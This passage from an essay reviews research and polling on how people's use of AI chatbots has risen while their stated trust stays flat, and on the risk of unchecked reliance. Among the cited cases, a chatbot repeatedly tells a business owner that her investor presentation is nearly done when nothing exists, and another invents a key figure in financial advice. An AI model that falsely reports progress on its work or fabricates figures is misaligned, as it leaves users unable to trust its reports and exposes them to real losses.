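For that to happen, people have to notice the change, and search users hardly noticed even when the AI summaries vanished. If each new model makes fewer obvious mistakes, people may also get fewer reminders to check, like drivers whose satnav has been right hundreds of times. People's habits could therefore settle more firmly with a series of improving models than with one that never changed.

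Even failures that people notice may not change their habits much. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore in 2025 through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, but ten hours before the meeting she had nothing and had to make the presentation herself. She kept using chatbots, partly because she felt they had helped her leave a religious cult.

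Sal, a medical student, asked a chatbot for investment advice and found out only after a long exchange that it had invented a key figure. He laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Beacock and colleagues argue that people keep using AI because it makes them feel more capable, and that the usual models of trust don't explain this. But Sal had continued the conversation without realising that the figure was false, so his low trust in the chatbot did not stop him from relying on it.

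Beacock's team and Viana's explain similar behaviour in nearly opposite ways, one by a feeling of capability and the other by pressure. They studied different people, and both explanations may be true of the same person on different days. Beacock's main participants were all daily users, so that group left out anyone who had given up after a bad mistake. Google, which makes one of the chatbots, funded the research.

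### Rising use and flat trust

Polls suggest that many other people use AI without trusting it much. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked American adults the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026. Ofcom's *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025) compares British adults in 2023 and 2024. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, surveyed Americans in the summers of 2024 and 2026.

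| Survey | Use | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, US, 2025 to 2026 | Had researched a topic with AI: 37%, then 51% | Could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time: 22%, then 21% |
| Ofcom, UK, 2023 to 2024 | Had used AI tools: 23%, then 31% | AI users who would trust an AI-written article more than a human one: 30%, then 28% |
| AP-NORC, US, 2024 to 2026 | Got information about government from a chatbot every day: 6%, then 11% | Confidence in AI's information "improved somewhat", but 49% still had little or none |

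Quinnipiac's figures give a minimum for how many people use AI without trusting it much. Even if everyone who trusted AI most of the time had also used it for research, at least 15% of adults in April 2025 had researched with AI but did not say they could trust it most of the time. By March 2026 that minimum had risen to 30%, more than half of all those who had used AI for research. Quinnipiac University called the contradiction between use and trust "striking", but it is a contradiction only if using something implies trusting it, and Viana's and Beacock's participants did not think it did.

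AP-NORC, by contrast, found that confidence rose somewhat. Its polls were two years apart and Quinnipiac's were eleven months apart, so trust may be growing too slowly to show up in a single year. But a global study led by the University of Melbourne, which repeated questions from 2022 in 17 countries, found that over a similar period people became less trusting and more worried as adoption increased (*Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, University of Melbourne, 2025).

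The latest British figures are harder to compare with earlier ones because Ofcom changed its methods and calls this year's trends only indicative. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 54% of adults used AI tools by autumn 2025. *Media audiences are engaged, but selective and skeptical* (Price, 2026), an article for a publishers' trade body, reports from the same research that 57% trust AI-generated news less than human-written news. The year before, 52% had said they would trust an AI-written article less. The increase may not be real, but the figures show no sign of growing trust.

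The people who use AI most also trust it most. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that in November 2025, 80% of Americans who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in its information, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who had never used it. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, but it asked about trust only once, and people who already trust AI may be more willing to use it.

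NORC's figures allow a rough test. In April 2025, 51% of Americans had never used AI in their personal lives, compared with 38% in November. If users and non-users had each been as trusting in April as they were in November, about 43% of adults would have had some trust in AI in April, compared with the 50% that NORC found in November. So if using AI made new users trust it as much as existing users did, trust should have risen by about seven percentage points in seven months. Quinnipiac found no rise over a slightly longer period, although its question set a higher bar for trust. New users may therefore be keeping their doubts, or established users may be losing trust, but polls that question different people each time can't distinguish between these explanations.

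Distrust doesn't seem to keep many people from using AI either. Mravunac, Žagi and Petrović (2026), in *Framework Domestication of AI Tools in the Everyday Lives of Croatian Citizens*, surveyed 500 people and asked the 118 who never used AI tools why not. Only 27% gave distrust as a reason, while 57% said they weren't familiar enough with the tools. Mravunac and colleagues conclude that domestication often breaks down at appropriation. If so, many people who haven't yet adopted AI may never have considered whether to trust it.

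### What people mean by trusting AI

Pollsters ask about trust in different ways, and none of the questions in the table is about whether people check AI's answers. Someone who tells Quinnipiac that she can trust AI "only some of the time" may be describing AI accurately, and she may check every answer or none. Ofcom's question is about who wrote an article, and a reader could prefer a human journalist on principle while letting Microsoft's Copilot summarise every meeting.

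The meaning of "AI" has also changed. In 2022, before ChatGPT, people in the Melbourne study may have had recommendation systems or self-driving cars in mind, so some of the fall in trust since then could come from people judging a different thing. The full report on that study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), also found that people trust AI's technical ability more than its safety, security or effect on society. A worker can therefore be wary of what AI may do to jobs and still trust the formulas it writes.

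A single poll can rank AI differently depending on the question. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), chatbots were the least trusted of 15 sources of information about government, with 7% of adults trusting them a great deal or quite a bit, compared with 22% for national television news. But 16% said that AI chat programs' results were always or often based on facts, close to the 18% who said so of reporting from the media. People may consider chatbots about as factual as the media but trust them less for information about government.

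What people say about relying on AI can also differ from what they do. When Ofcom's interviewers asked Jenny, aged 31, about the AI summaries in Google's search results, she said, "I kind of read it. I don't rely on it," and then explained that she found them useful for basic questions. If a summary answers a basic question and she looks no further, she has reasonably relied on it, but she probably takes "rely" to mean something more serious.

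Gillespie and colleagues came closer to measuring the norm itself by asking employees what they did at work. Two in three reported relying on AI output without evaluating it, which could mean once or every day, and more than half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Yet only 46% of all those surveyed were willing to trust AI systems. Half of the employees feared being left behind if they did not use AI, which supports Viana and colleagues' account of pressure. Over half also avoided revealing when they had used it.

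The Behavioural Insights Team's chain therefore looks more plausible for behaviour than for opinions. People have quickly got used to using AI, often without checking its output, while their stated trust has hardly changed. Their stated wariness may offer little protection against lock-in. If an office keeps accepting AI summaries without checking them, it makes little practical difference that most of its staff would say they are wary of AI.

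### Following the same people

The lock-in argument assumes that a person who checks answers in the first month will check fewer by the twelfth. Testing this requires following the same people and recording what they check. Viana's and Beacock's teams both worked within a few months of 2025 and relied on participants' memories for anything earlier. Beacock and colleagues noted that the effects of longer use in everyday life remained unclear.

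Ofcom's Adults' Media Lives project, one of the longest-running studies of this kind, has interviewed about 20 people at home since 2005, and more than half of them have taken part for at least 15 years. In 2024 many were using ChatGPT or Copilot regularly, mostly for limited tasks at work, and found them helpful but not revolutionary. One had asked ChatGPT to plan a trip to Thailand. A year later, some had asked AI for advice about a relationship breakup or used it for company while working from home. This fits the Behavioural Insights Team's prediction that people would move from small tasks to more personal ones. But the group is tiny, the people asking about breakups may not be those who started with office tasks, and Ofcom did not record whether anyone checked the advice.

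Viana and colleagues cite another study that followed people over time, by Athanasios Polyportis (2024), but it examined what changed students' use of ChatGPT, not whether they checked its answers. The Rutgers chat logs cover about a year of the same students' messages, and researchers could look for a decline in doubt in logs like those. They would need far more students, because the Rutgers students so seldom expressed doubt, and the logs would still miss checking done outside the chat.

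Most of the other evidence comes from one-off surveys that compare heavier users with lighter ones. The Behavioural Insights Team describes a survey of 666 people in which frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking, and another of 319 knowledge workers in which those who trusted AI more thought less critically about its output. Either result could arise because less critical people are more inclined to use and trust AI. The team also cites a study in which trainee radiologists became more accurate with AI and correctly overruled it when it was wrong, so regular use need not weaken judgement, at least among people training to make that judgement themselves. The doctoral student with the faulty graph also became more careful after two years.

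Checking less would not always be a bad sign, because the models change too. The user in the earlier example accepted 8 of the system's 20 wrong answers, or 40%. Suppose a later model gets only 5 in 100 wrong and the user, who now rarely checks, accepts 4 of them. Her over-reliance rate has doubled to 80%, but she believes half as many false answers as before. She could still be worse off if she used to ask about actors' ages and now asks about her medicines. To find out whether people like her are settling into a harmful habit, researchers would need to give the same users questions with known answers every few months, and record which model they were using and what was at stake.
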